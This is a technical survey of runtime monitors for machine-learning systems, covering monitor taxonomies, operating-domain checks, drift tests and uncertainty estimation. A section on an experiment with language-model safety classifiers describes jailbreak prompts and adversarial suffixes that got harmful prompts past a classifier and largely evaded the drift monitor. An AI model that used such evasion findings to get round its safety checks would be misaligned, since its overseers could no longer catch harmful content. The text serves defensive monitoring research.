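Dario and colleagues describe their classification as threat-based, but in practice OOD and OMS monitors differ in the signal they use, which makes it a classification by position. Dario and colleagues accept that an OMS monitor may catch inputs that the other two kinds are meant for. For example, activation boxes can react to fog. They also insist that evaluators must judge OMS monitors by the model's errors, regardless of what the detector's inventors intended.

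A brightness check in a car factory shows how easily the labels can be confused. Kaakai and Raffi monitored a model that classifies photographs of welds. They set the acceptable range of brightness by finding where the model's performance fell sharply, treated this range as part of the ODD, and called the check OOD detection. Since the limits came from the errors of one particular model, the check could arguably be called OMS detection, but the rule of Dario and colleagues would forbid this because the check uses only the image.

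### Five detectors under six classifications

In the table, an asterisk marks a placement that follows from the authors' definitions but that they do not state themselves.

| Classification | Position check | Autoencoder | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Activation boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni and colleagues | No category* | OOD detection | Uncertainty and OOD detection | OOD detection | OOD detection* |
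| Rahman and colleagues | No category* | Uncertainty | Uncertainty | Uncertainty* | Inconsistency |
| Zhang and colleagues | No category* | Unknown rejection* | Failure or unknown rejection* | Unknown or fake rejection* | Unknown rejection* |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Other sensors* | Inputs | Outputs | Hidden layers | Hidden layers |
| Schotschneider and colleagues | No category* | Inputs, OOD errors | Outputs, threat varies | Hidden layers, OOD errors* | Hidden layers, OOD errors |
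| Dario and colleagues | ODD monitor | OOD monitor | OMS monitor | OMS monitor | OMS monitor |

Mohseni and colleagues classify Mahalanobis distance as an OOD method, Ferreira and colleagues as a hidden-layer monitor, and Dario and colleagues as an OMS monitor. The first two labels are compatible, since one describes a task and the other a position. The first and third conflict because Mohseni and colleagues and Dario and colleagues define OOD differently. Readers of an experiment in which "OOD monitors" did well therefore need to know which definition the experimenters used.

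The position check fits poorly into nearly every classification. Ferreira and colleagues' closest category is "other sensors", but the methods they put there compare a sensor reading with the model's prediction, and a position check does not use the prediction. As Ferreira and colleagues complain, most surveys began with papers on machine learning and then looked for categories. Such a collection is unlikely to include a simple rule about an aircraft's position, even if a safety engineer would install that rule first.

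### The case for grouping by threat

A safety analysis produces a list of threats, so a catalogue of monitors organized by threat is convenient. An engineer can look up each threat and see whether there is a monitor for it. Mohseni and colleagues offer their taxonomy as a checklist for this purpose, and Dario and colleagues argue that linking each monitor to a threat makes a combined system easier to design.

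Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, take this approach furthest. In their method, designers start from what the system must guarantee, such as correctness or privacy. They then identify the inputs, intermediate results and outputs where a threat to that guarantee is likely, and put monitors only there. The paper helps them choose with a table of threats and suitable monitors for 26 combinations of data type and system property. Ten of the combinations have only a question mark because the researchers found no suitable monitor. These gaps, which a list of detectors arranged by position would not have revealed, include noisy audio and the re-identification of patients from anonymous medical signals.

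However, a detector already exists for one of the ten gaps, sycophancy, which is a language model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues classify sycophancy as an explainability problem and give it a question mark in their table. Later in the same paper, they design a diagnostic system for heart disease and include a sycophancy monitor to protect correctness. The monitor comes from a collection of language-model detectors that the table already cites under correctness and safety. They seem to have missed it under explainability because they had listed it under those other headings.

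This kind of mistake supports the objection of Ferreira and colleagues, who prefer to group methods by position because many detection mechanisms work against several threats. For Mahalanobis distance, for example, Dario and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues that presents a single framework for detecting both OOD samples and adversarial attacks. Mohseni and colleagues list Mahalanobis distance only under OOD detection, so a reader looking for protection against attackers would not find it. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods based on softmax scores have also shown promise against novelty, covariate shift and adversarial inputs, although they seem to do worse at detecting the model's actual errors. A catalogue by threat would have to list these methods under several threats or leave out some of their uses.

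Ferreira and colleagues still want evaluators to test monitors on every relevant threat, but they reject classifying detectors permanently by threat. This seems right, because a detector can be classified from its design, whereas it takes experiments to find which threats it can handle, and the results may change with the network or the data.

### What a good taxonomy should do

Two engineers who know how a detector works should be able to classify it the same way. Disagreements such as the one over Monte Carlo dropout are much less likely if each dimension of the taxonomy answers only one question. "Does using this monitor require changing the model?" and "Which signal does it read?" are both good questions, but "internal or output?" mixes them.

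In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and recorded separately which part of a system a monitor observes, which property it checks and which technique it uses. They formed most of their categories by labelling the ideas in each source, then merging categories that overlapped and splitting those that covered distinct ideas. For the parts of a system, they also used known software architectures to define five layers, from data preparation to the application that uses the predictions.

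One of the layers covers agents built on generative models, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. A monitor that checks only an agent's final answer may miss an unsafe action the agent took to reach it, even when the answer is correct. Classifications designed for image classifiers have no obvious category for monitors that check the intermediate steps. They also have trouble accommodating monitors that examine the long series of queries that can reveal model extraction, so a taxonomy meant to cover all runtime threats should record how much history a monitor examines.

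With separate dimensions, the entry for Mahalanobis distance would record that the method uses hidden-layer activations, needs no examples of failures and examines one input at a time. The entry would also list OOD samples and adversarial inputs as the intended targets. Another column would give the test results for each threat, along with the network and dataset used. An engineer could still search by threat, and an empty cell would mean only that nobody had recorded a test.

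### What the tick marks measure

Schotschneider and colleagues combine position and threat in a table that seems to offer what an engineer needs, but it has no legend explaining the one, two or three tick marks in each cell. The caption refers only to which methods "address" which concerns. More ticks could mean that a method works better or that researchers have published more about it.

The survey also lists 16 papers, with what each one monitors and which events it captures. Thirteen monitor a single position, so the ticks can be compared with the number of papers. A few papers require some judgement to place.

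| Position | Generalisation errors | OOD errors | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 tick, 0 papers | 1 tick, 2 papers | 1 tick, 1 paper |
| Hidden layers | 2 ticks, 1 paper | 3 ticks, 5 papers | 2 ticks, 0 papers |
| Outputs | 1 tick, 1 paper | 2 ticks, 1 paper | 1 tick, 1 paper |

The thirteenth paper concerns silent data corruption, which has no column in the table. The cell with the most ticks also has the most papers, but otherwise the number of ticks is a poor match for the number of papers. Hidden-layer monitoring has two ticks for adversarial attacks, although no paper on the list uses activations alone to catch them. Three further papers combine several kinds of monitoring, and one of these covers all three threats. However these three are classified, outputs have at least as many papers on attacks as hidden layers do, yet hidden layers get more ticks.

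The ticks can't be a measure of effectiveness either, at least not one that a reader could check, because the survey gives no detection rates for the 16 methods, whose inventors tested them on data ranging from handwritten digits to laser scans of traffic. The single tick for input monitoring against generalisation errors is especially puzzling. A monitor that sees only the input has little evidence of such errors unless it has learned from the model's past failures, and Schotschneider and colleagues say their survey excludes monitors of that type. The ticks are probably the researchers' overall impression of the literature, which is reasonable to publish but a poor basis for choosing a safety component.

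A table comparing the methods' effectiveness would be hard to fill in at present. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which several detectors gave unsatisfactory results, although the original papers had reported good ones. Evidence from real use is even rarer. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in a live system.

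## Checks on operating conditions and input data

Some monitors compare the operating conditions with a written specification, or the input with the training data. Neither check uses the model being protected, so either can run before it. In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues ran both checks before the detector, so rejected images never reached it.

### The landing cone

The runway monitor checks six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and orientation. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) draws on aeronautical standards to define the permitted region, called the generic landing approach cone. The cone is defined relative to the aiming point, a marked spot on the runway 300 metres beyond the near end.

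| Quantity | Meaning | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the aiming point along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | Slope of the line between aircraft and aiming point | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Sideways angle between that line and the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | Heading relative to the runway | −10° to 10° |
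| Pitch | Nose up or down relative to the horizontal | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | Tilt of the wings | −10° to 10° |

The monitor accepts an image only if all six values are in range. For example, it rejects an image if the aircraft is two nautical miles out, on a 3° slope and perfectly lined up, but its wings tilt by 12°. The limits on the path angles make the region a cone, so four degrees to the side is about 390 metres at the far end and only about 10 metres at the near end.

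The great advantage of rules like these over learned monitors is that engineers can verify them exhaustively. But the rules need accurate readings. Dario and colleagues assumed that satellite navigation and motion sensors would supply these readings, but their experiment took the values from the dataset's records, so it did not include sensor errors.

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested an ODD monitor in flight. Their drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site, and a neural network detected people in images from its downward-facing camera. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres, but the network's ODD covered only heights of 20 to 50 metres above the ground, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10° of vertical, and positions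 inside set boundaries on the map. Height matters because a person covers fewer pixels from higher up. The navigation system reports height relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor had to subtract the terrain height, taken from an elevation map, to get the height above the ground.

The team made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins, and labelled 587 randomly chosen images. Across all the images, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. For images inside the ODD, the figures were 96% and 87%. This is a large improvement, but some flights were far outside the limits, at heights of 10 and 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°. The test gives little information about a drone at 52 metres, where the monitor would reject the image and the network would probably still work.

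### Weather and other hard conditions

The runway monitor had no weather records, so it could not check the ODD's requirement of clear daylight. Cappi and colleagues had included that requirement because Google Earth Studio, which they used to generate their images, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights, not because of a known hazard. The requirement became obsolete when they later added a flight simulator that could simulate both.

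A weather restriction is reliable only if the weather is measured accurately. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) presents a safety argument for automated trucks that may not drive in heavy snowfall. The argument that a truck responds safely when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD) depends on a separate claim that the truck determines the snowfall correctly. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the techniques for measuring operating conditions as largely unstandardised.

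Cappi and colleagues suggest translating weather into image properties, such as contrast and brightness, with ranges that cover every permitted kind of weather. Developers must then justify the translation. For example, mist lowers contrast, but a grey runway among grey fields may also lower it.

Conditions can also depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often state a range for each condition separately, but find it almost impossible to write down such dependencies in advance. The landing cone also depends on another rule, which requires the aircraft's forward camera to show the whole runway. At 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) from the aiming point, the camera cannot do this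 because the aircraft has already passed the near end of the runway.

Christensen and colleagues build the ODD from recorded operations instead. Each recorded state becomes an anchor point, and a new state $x$ has an affinity $\alpha_i(x)$ to anchor $i$ that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. The overall affinity is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

Each anchor has a width that sets how far its influence extends. A state one width away from two anchors has an affinity of 0.61 to each and 0.85 overall, while a state three widths from both has an overall affinity of 0.02. The monitor accepts states above a threshold. If a state known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the method shrinks the anchors responsible. Christensen and colleagues avoid neural networks here because a learned detector would itself need an ODD. Their method can represent complicated dependencies,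 but only between measured conditions.

A monitor that waits until a system reaches the limit of its operational design domain (ODD) may raise the alarm too late. Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, therefore learn monitors that predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD.

### Four numbers per image

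Torens and colleagues also checked the camera images themselves. After interviewing experts on perception, they chose four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255, the largest possible value.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours. It is zero for a grey image, and haze tends to lower it.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey values are. If a share $p(i)$ of the pixels has grey value $i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p(i) \log_2 p(i)$, divided by its maximum of 8. Torens and colleagues use it in place of contrast, which has no standard measure.
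- Edge amount is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. A standard edge filter gives each pixel a value, and values of 25 or more count as edges.

For example, an image of four grey pixels with values 50, 50, 100 and 200 has an average value of 100, so its brightness is 0.39. Its saturation is 0 because the pixels are grey. Half the pixels share one value and each of the other two values accounts for a quarter, so the entropy is 1.5, or 0.19 after scaling.

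Developers compute the four properties for every training image and fit each property with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They then set limits that exclude the extremes of each curve. If 0.5% of the area under the brightness curve lies below 0.22 and 0.5% lies above 0.81, a monitor that rejects images outside these limits will reject 1% of normal images. In the version that Dario and colleagues adapted, an image fails if any of its four properties is out of range.

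The false alarms add up. If the four checks are independent and each rejects 1% of normal images, the chance that at least one of them rejects a given normal image is

$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.039$$

or about one image in 25. At ten frames a second, that is an average of one false alarm every two and a half seconds, although in practice they would come in bursts because successive frames look alike. If developers cut off 1% at both ends of each curve, the rate rises to 7.8%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each check may reject only about 0.25% of normal images. Correlated checks raise fewer false alarms in total, but four 1% checks can never go below 1% together.

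This calculation also depends on new images following the fitted curves. Dario and colleagues' monitor rejected about 19% of the uncorrupted test images, which showed runways that were not in the training set.

Separate limits on each image property miss unusual combinations. If sunny training images are bright and colourful and overcast ones are dark and pale, an image that is bright but pale may pass both checks even though nothing like it occurred in training. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the properties vary together. They apply it to the image properties rather than to a network's activations.

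For their last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge amount never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the images perfectly. The other three properties detect blur poorly because they don't depend on where the pixels are, and randomly shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would leave them unchanged.

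### Autoencoders

Simple image properties contain almost no information about what an image shows. Dario and colleagues argue that a monitor can detect unfamiliar content only with a method complex enough to interpret it.

An autoencoder is one candidate. Its first half compresses the image into a short list of numbers, perhaps 64 in place of several thousand, and its second half rebuilds the image from that list. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, usually the average squared difference per pixel:

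$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

If pixels of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 come back as 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, and the score is about 0.007.

The method assumes that the autoencoder's short list of numbers has room only for patterns that are common in the training data. An autoencoder trained on roads should therefore rebuild roads well and a deer badly. But a plain image is easy to rebuild even if it is unfamiliar, and a familiar image full of leaves may come back blurred, so the score depends partly on how much detail the image contains. Other monitors look for outliers among the lists instead of using the rebuilt image.

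### Likelihood and its failure

A generative model can instead learn a probability density $p(x)$ over whole images. Training raises $p(x)$ for the training images, so a low $p(x)$ should indicate an unfamiliar input. A monitor can therefore use $-\log p(x)$ as its suspicion score.

In practice, a generative model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like its training data. Nalisnick and colleagues, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to images like those in CIFAR-10. A monitor that rejected inputs with low likelihoods would have been more likely to reject the familiar images than the house numbers. Models trained on house numbers, however, gave lower likelihoods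 to the animals and vehicles.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced this partly to the statistics of the two datasets. The house numbers have similar average pixel values but vary less around them. A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose it treats every pixel value as an independent draw from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. For images with the same average but variance $v$, the expected log-density per value is

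$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2}$$

which rises as $v$ falls. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, images with a variance of 0.25 gain 0.375 per value over the training images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the total gain is 1,152, an enormous difference on a logarithmic scale.

An input can also have a high density without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it. Likewise, a flat grey image can have a higher density than any real photograph. A monitor could reject inputs with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones, but this doesn't help when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar likelihoods.

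Other researchers attribute the problem to what the likelihood measures. Ren and colleagues argued in 2019 that background pixels can dominate it, and proposed dividing it by the likelihood from a second model that captures mainly the background. Serrà and colleagues argued in 2020 that simple images receive high likelihoods, and corrected for this using the size of the compressed image file. These explanations overlap, since a plain background varies little and compresses well. They all imply that a raw likelihood is an unsafe score for detecting unfamiliar content.

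### Detecting drift in a stream

All the methods so far check one input at a time. Drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, and it can occur without any extreme values. If the normal range of brightness is 0.22 to 0.81 and the daily average gradually rises from 0.5 to 0.6, nearly every image still passes. A drift test compares a group of recent readings with a reference group from a period when the system was working normally.

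The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the two groups' cumulative distributions, which give the share of readings at or below each value:

$$D = \sup_x \bigl|\hat{F}_{\text{recent}}(x) - \hat{F}_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr|$$

Suppose five reference images have brightness values of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and five recent ones have 0.52, 0.57, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.70. Three fifths of the reference values are at or below 0.50, but none of the recent values are. No other brightness value gives a larger gap between the two shares, so $D$ is 0.6. With only five readings in each group, a gap at least this large arises by chance about 36% of the time, so real monitors use windows of a hundred readings or more.

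A monitor that tests every new window at a 5% error rate will eventually raise a false alarm, even if nothing changes. Martingale tests address this by having the monitor bet, with a starting wealth of 1, that the inputs have changed. The monitor converts each reading into a p-value, roughly the share of reference readings at least as extreme, and multiplies its wealth by a factor such as $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$. An ordinary reading with $p = 0.5$ multiplies the wealth by 0.49, and a surprising one with $p = 0.01$ multiplies it by 7.5. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, meaning that the factor averages 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 5% chance that the wealth reaches 20, however long the monitor runs.

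In exchange for this guarantee, the gambler loses almost everything during a long quiet period. After ten readings at $p = 0.5$, less than a thousandth of the wealth remains, and the monitor must win back the loss before it can detect a change. A scan martingale avoids this by starting a new bet at every step and keeping only the most recent ones. With 50 bets running, the alarm level rises to 1,000, and four readings in a row at $p = 0.01$ would reach it.

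### A test on safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied both tests to classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. The monitor tracked the classifiers' output scores rather than the prompts, so it depended on the model, but the tests would work the same way on brightness or any other numeric measurement.

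The main experiment combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes (100 and 200 scores) and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. Leong set the alarm threshold for the KS statistic using 50 streams without a shift, and paired every run with a control stream of harmless prompts. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and the control stream triggered no alarm.

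The KS monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. It never missed a shift altogether. In the 106 failures, it raised an alarm too early, on the control stream, or both. With the smaller window, a successful alarm took an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift began. The delay depended heavily on the pairing of classifier and shift, as these averages over both window sizes show:

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
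|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Mixed-language wording | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long multi-part prompts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Published jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions) | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters, and the other two are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Paraphrases took much longer to detect through the language models than through the small classifiers. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to fool DeBERTa, took longer to detect through DeBERTa than any other shift.

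These results are for an easy version of the problem. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so the monitor could respond to the changed mix of classes as well as to the new wording. The experiment did not test whether alarms coincide with a loss of accuracy. Some of the shifts also did not match their names. The software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless padding from 200 of the 300 long prompts.

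The scan martingale raised false alarms on at most 1% of unshifted streams, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the KS monitor, and it needed no separate threshold for each classifier. But it was much less sensitive on the large models. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of the stream, it detected the change in 13% of the Llama Guard streams, while the KS monitor detected it in 97%. Leong does not claim a proven limit on false alarms over long periods, because the test reuses one fixed set of reference scores and keeps starting new bets.

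Ordinary variety in the traffic was a bigger problem for the KS monitor. When Leong mixed in harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The monitor had detected a real but harmless change in the distribution. Recalibrating on a representative sample brought the rate down to 2.6%.

Successful attacks had the opposite effect. Leong also streamed 22 prompts whose suffixes had made DeBERTa classify harmful content as safe. Most of these prompts scored like harmless ones, and the monitor on DeBERTa missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

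### What input checks miss

A small object barely affects the properties of a whole image. A dog that covers 1% of the pixels can change the average brightness by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an adversarial change of two grey levels per pixel has even less effect. A more detailed model of the image may detect the dog, but not a pattern that was already in the training data, such as a backdoor trigger.

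Drift tests on the inputs miss concept drift. For example, when a familiar pattern of card payments becomes typical of fraud, the KS statistic can stay low while the model's error rate rises.

Input checks also give the same result whichever model receives the input. If two pedestrian detectors receive the same slightly foggy image and only one finds the pedestrian, the image still has the same brightness, reconstruction error and likelihood for both. A monitor that relies on these measures will therefore either reject the first detector's correct prediction or accept the second's dangerous one, depending on its threshold.

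## Uncertainty estimation

An uncertainty estimate comes from the model's own predictions, so two pedestrian detectors can produce different estimates for the same foggy image. It may therefore catch errors on in-distribution inputs, where the input alone gives little sign of a problem.

### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the model

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the model had learned its task perfectly. For example, a distant figure that covers six pixels may be a pedestrian or a post, and more training images will not show which it is. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which arises because the training data leave several plausible models that give different predictions for the input. More data of the right kind would reduce this uncertainty. According to *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*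 (2025), aleatoric uncertainty is higher where training examples are dense but conflicting, and epistemic uncertainty is higher where examples are sparse.

In principle, epistemic uncertainty should reveal novelty, semantic shift and covariate shift, because all three involve inputs that differ from the training examples. Aleatoric uncertainty should reveal in-distribution errors on ambiguous inputs. Fog can raise both, since it makes the image unusual and hides a pedestrian. An ODD violation may raise neither if the model handles the input well, and an attacker may choose an alteration that leaves the model confident.

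The distinction also depends on the sensors. A laser scan might show whether the six pixels depict a post, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for a system limited to that camera image.

### Softmax confidence as a score

The cheapest uncertainty score is softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how well it separates wrong predictions from correct ones on three image collections:

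| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | AUROC for detecting errors | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photograph) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

Confidence ranks predictions well, but its value can be misleading. The digit classifier classified random noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. One reason is that softmax exponentiates the logits. Doubling the logits of the pedestrian image from 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5 to 8.0, 4.0 and 1.0 leaves the classes in the same order but raises the confidence from 0.86 to 0.98.

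### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. To measure the departure from this ideal, evaluators sort $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

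$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 are correct. The second has 40 with an average confidence of 0.65, and 24 are correct. Accuracy and average confidence differ by 0.10 in the first bin and 0.05 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

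Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4% to 10% on most of their datasets. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer network, although the deeper network was more accurate. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by making its predictions more confident.

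Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose $T$ using labelled data held out of training. With $T = 2$, the pedestrian's logits become 2.0, 1.0 and 0.25, and the confidence falls from 0.86 to 0.65. The predicted class never changes, because the division preserves the order of the logits. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the deep network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

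Temperature scaling helps a monitor much less than it helps calibration. With two classes, it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so a monitor with a suitably adjusted threshold rejects the same inputs as before. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 uncertainty methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* and found the same pattern on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but was no better than the unscaled classifier at separating wrong predictions from correct ones.

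Calibration is measured over a population of predictions, so it does not guarantee that the confidence in any single prediction is reliable. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 images, and is right on 76 of the 80 daytime scenes but only 4 of the 20 night scenes. It is perfectly calibrated over the 100 images, yet its accuracy at night is 20%. A classifier that always has a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time is also calibrated, but a monitor can't use its confidence to find the errors because every prediction has the same value.

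Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration data and the later inputs come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration deteriorated under distribution shift. The ranking of predictions by uncertainty can deteriorate less. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet images more and more heavily, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images and classes, the AUROC fell along with the accuracy.

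Even if its AUROC stays constant, a monitor misses more errors as the model gets worse. A monitor that catches 80% of errors misses 4 when the model gets 20 of 100 images wrong, and 15 when the model gets 75 wrong.

### Dropout, ensembles and disagreement

A single softmax output cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one, so researchers compare several predictions for the same input. Monte Carlo dropout produces these predictions by running one network repeatedly with different units switched off. A deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks, usually with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods, which estimate a probability distribution over a network's weights.

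The idea behind both is that training forces the members to agree on familiar inputs, while nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. To measure the disagreement, researchers use entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a 50/50 split between two classes. If member $m$ outputs probabilities $p_m$ and the average over all $M$ members is $\bar{p}$, then

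$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric part}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic part}}$$

The term $I$ is the mutual information between the class and the choice of member, or how much knowing which member made the prediction would help in guessing the class. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. In practice, researchers compute it by subtracting the members' average entropy from the total entropy, as *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) explains.

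Suppose an ensemble has to decide between pedestrian and cyclist:

| Members' predictions | Average prediction | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half certain of pedestrian, half certain of cyclist | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half 90/10, half 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A monitor that uses only the average prediction cannot distinguish the three inputs. The decomposition attributes the uncertainty to the image when every member predicts 50/50, and to the models when each member is certain but their predictions differ.

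The monitor should probably reject all three predictions, so the difference matters more for what happens afterwards. A closer look or another sensor may resolve an ambiguous image, whereas developers can address disagreement by labelling similar images and retraining.

### Whether estimators separate the two kinds

The aleatoric and epistemic parts of an uncertainty estimate can measure nearly the same thing. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet and measured the rank correlation between the two parts, where 1 means they rank the images in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, so images with high aleatoric scores usually had high epistemic scores too. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers estimated that this accounts for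 a correlation of at most 0.45.

Combining unrelated methods came closer to separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Softmax entropy and a Mahalanobis-distance score had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was also uncorrelated with disagreement among human labellers, the measure used for true aleatoric uncertainty.

Human disagreement is an imperfect reference, and the true epistemic uncertainty for real images is unknown. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided these problems by taking the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generating the target values from a known random process. They could then calculate the true uncertainty and compare it with estimates from 17 methods. Rank correlations between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric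 uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

The two kinds of uncertainty were less entangled in tests by Wizgall and colleagues than on ImageNet. For an ensemble of neural networks, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.36. The true quantities had a correlation of 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty meant the spread of functions that are plausible given the data. Most methods' estimates looked more entangled when the deployed model's error also counted as epistemic. The tests covered only regression (predicting a number), so they do not overturn the ImageNet result for image classifiers.

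Even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty may fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used the models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty to detect red ones. The ensemble of neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.97, and a Gaussian-process model that had been among the best at matching the true uncertainty reached 0.98. When the researchers kept only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.67 and the Gaussian-process model's to 0.53, barely above chance.

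*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) suggests starting from a practical task, such as deciding when not to answer, and choosing whichever estimators solve it. This seems sensible for a runtime monitor, since a score can detect errors well even if nobody can say which kind of uncertainty it measures.

### Answer or abstain

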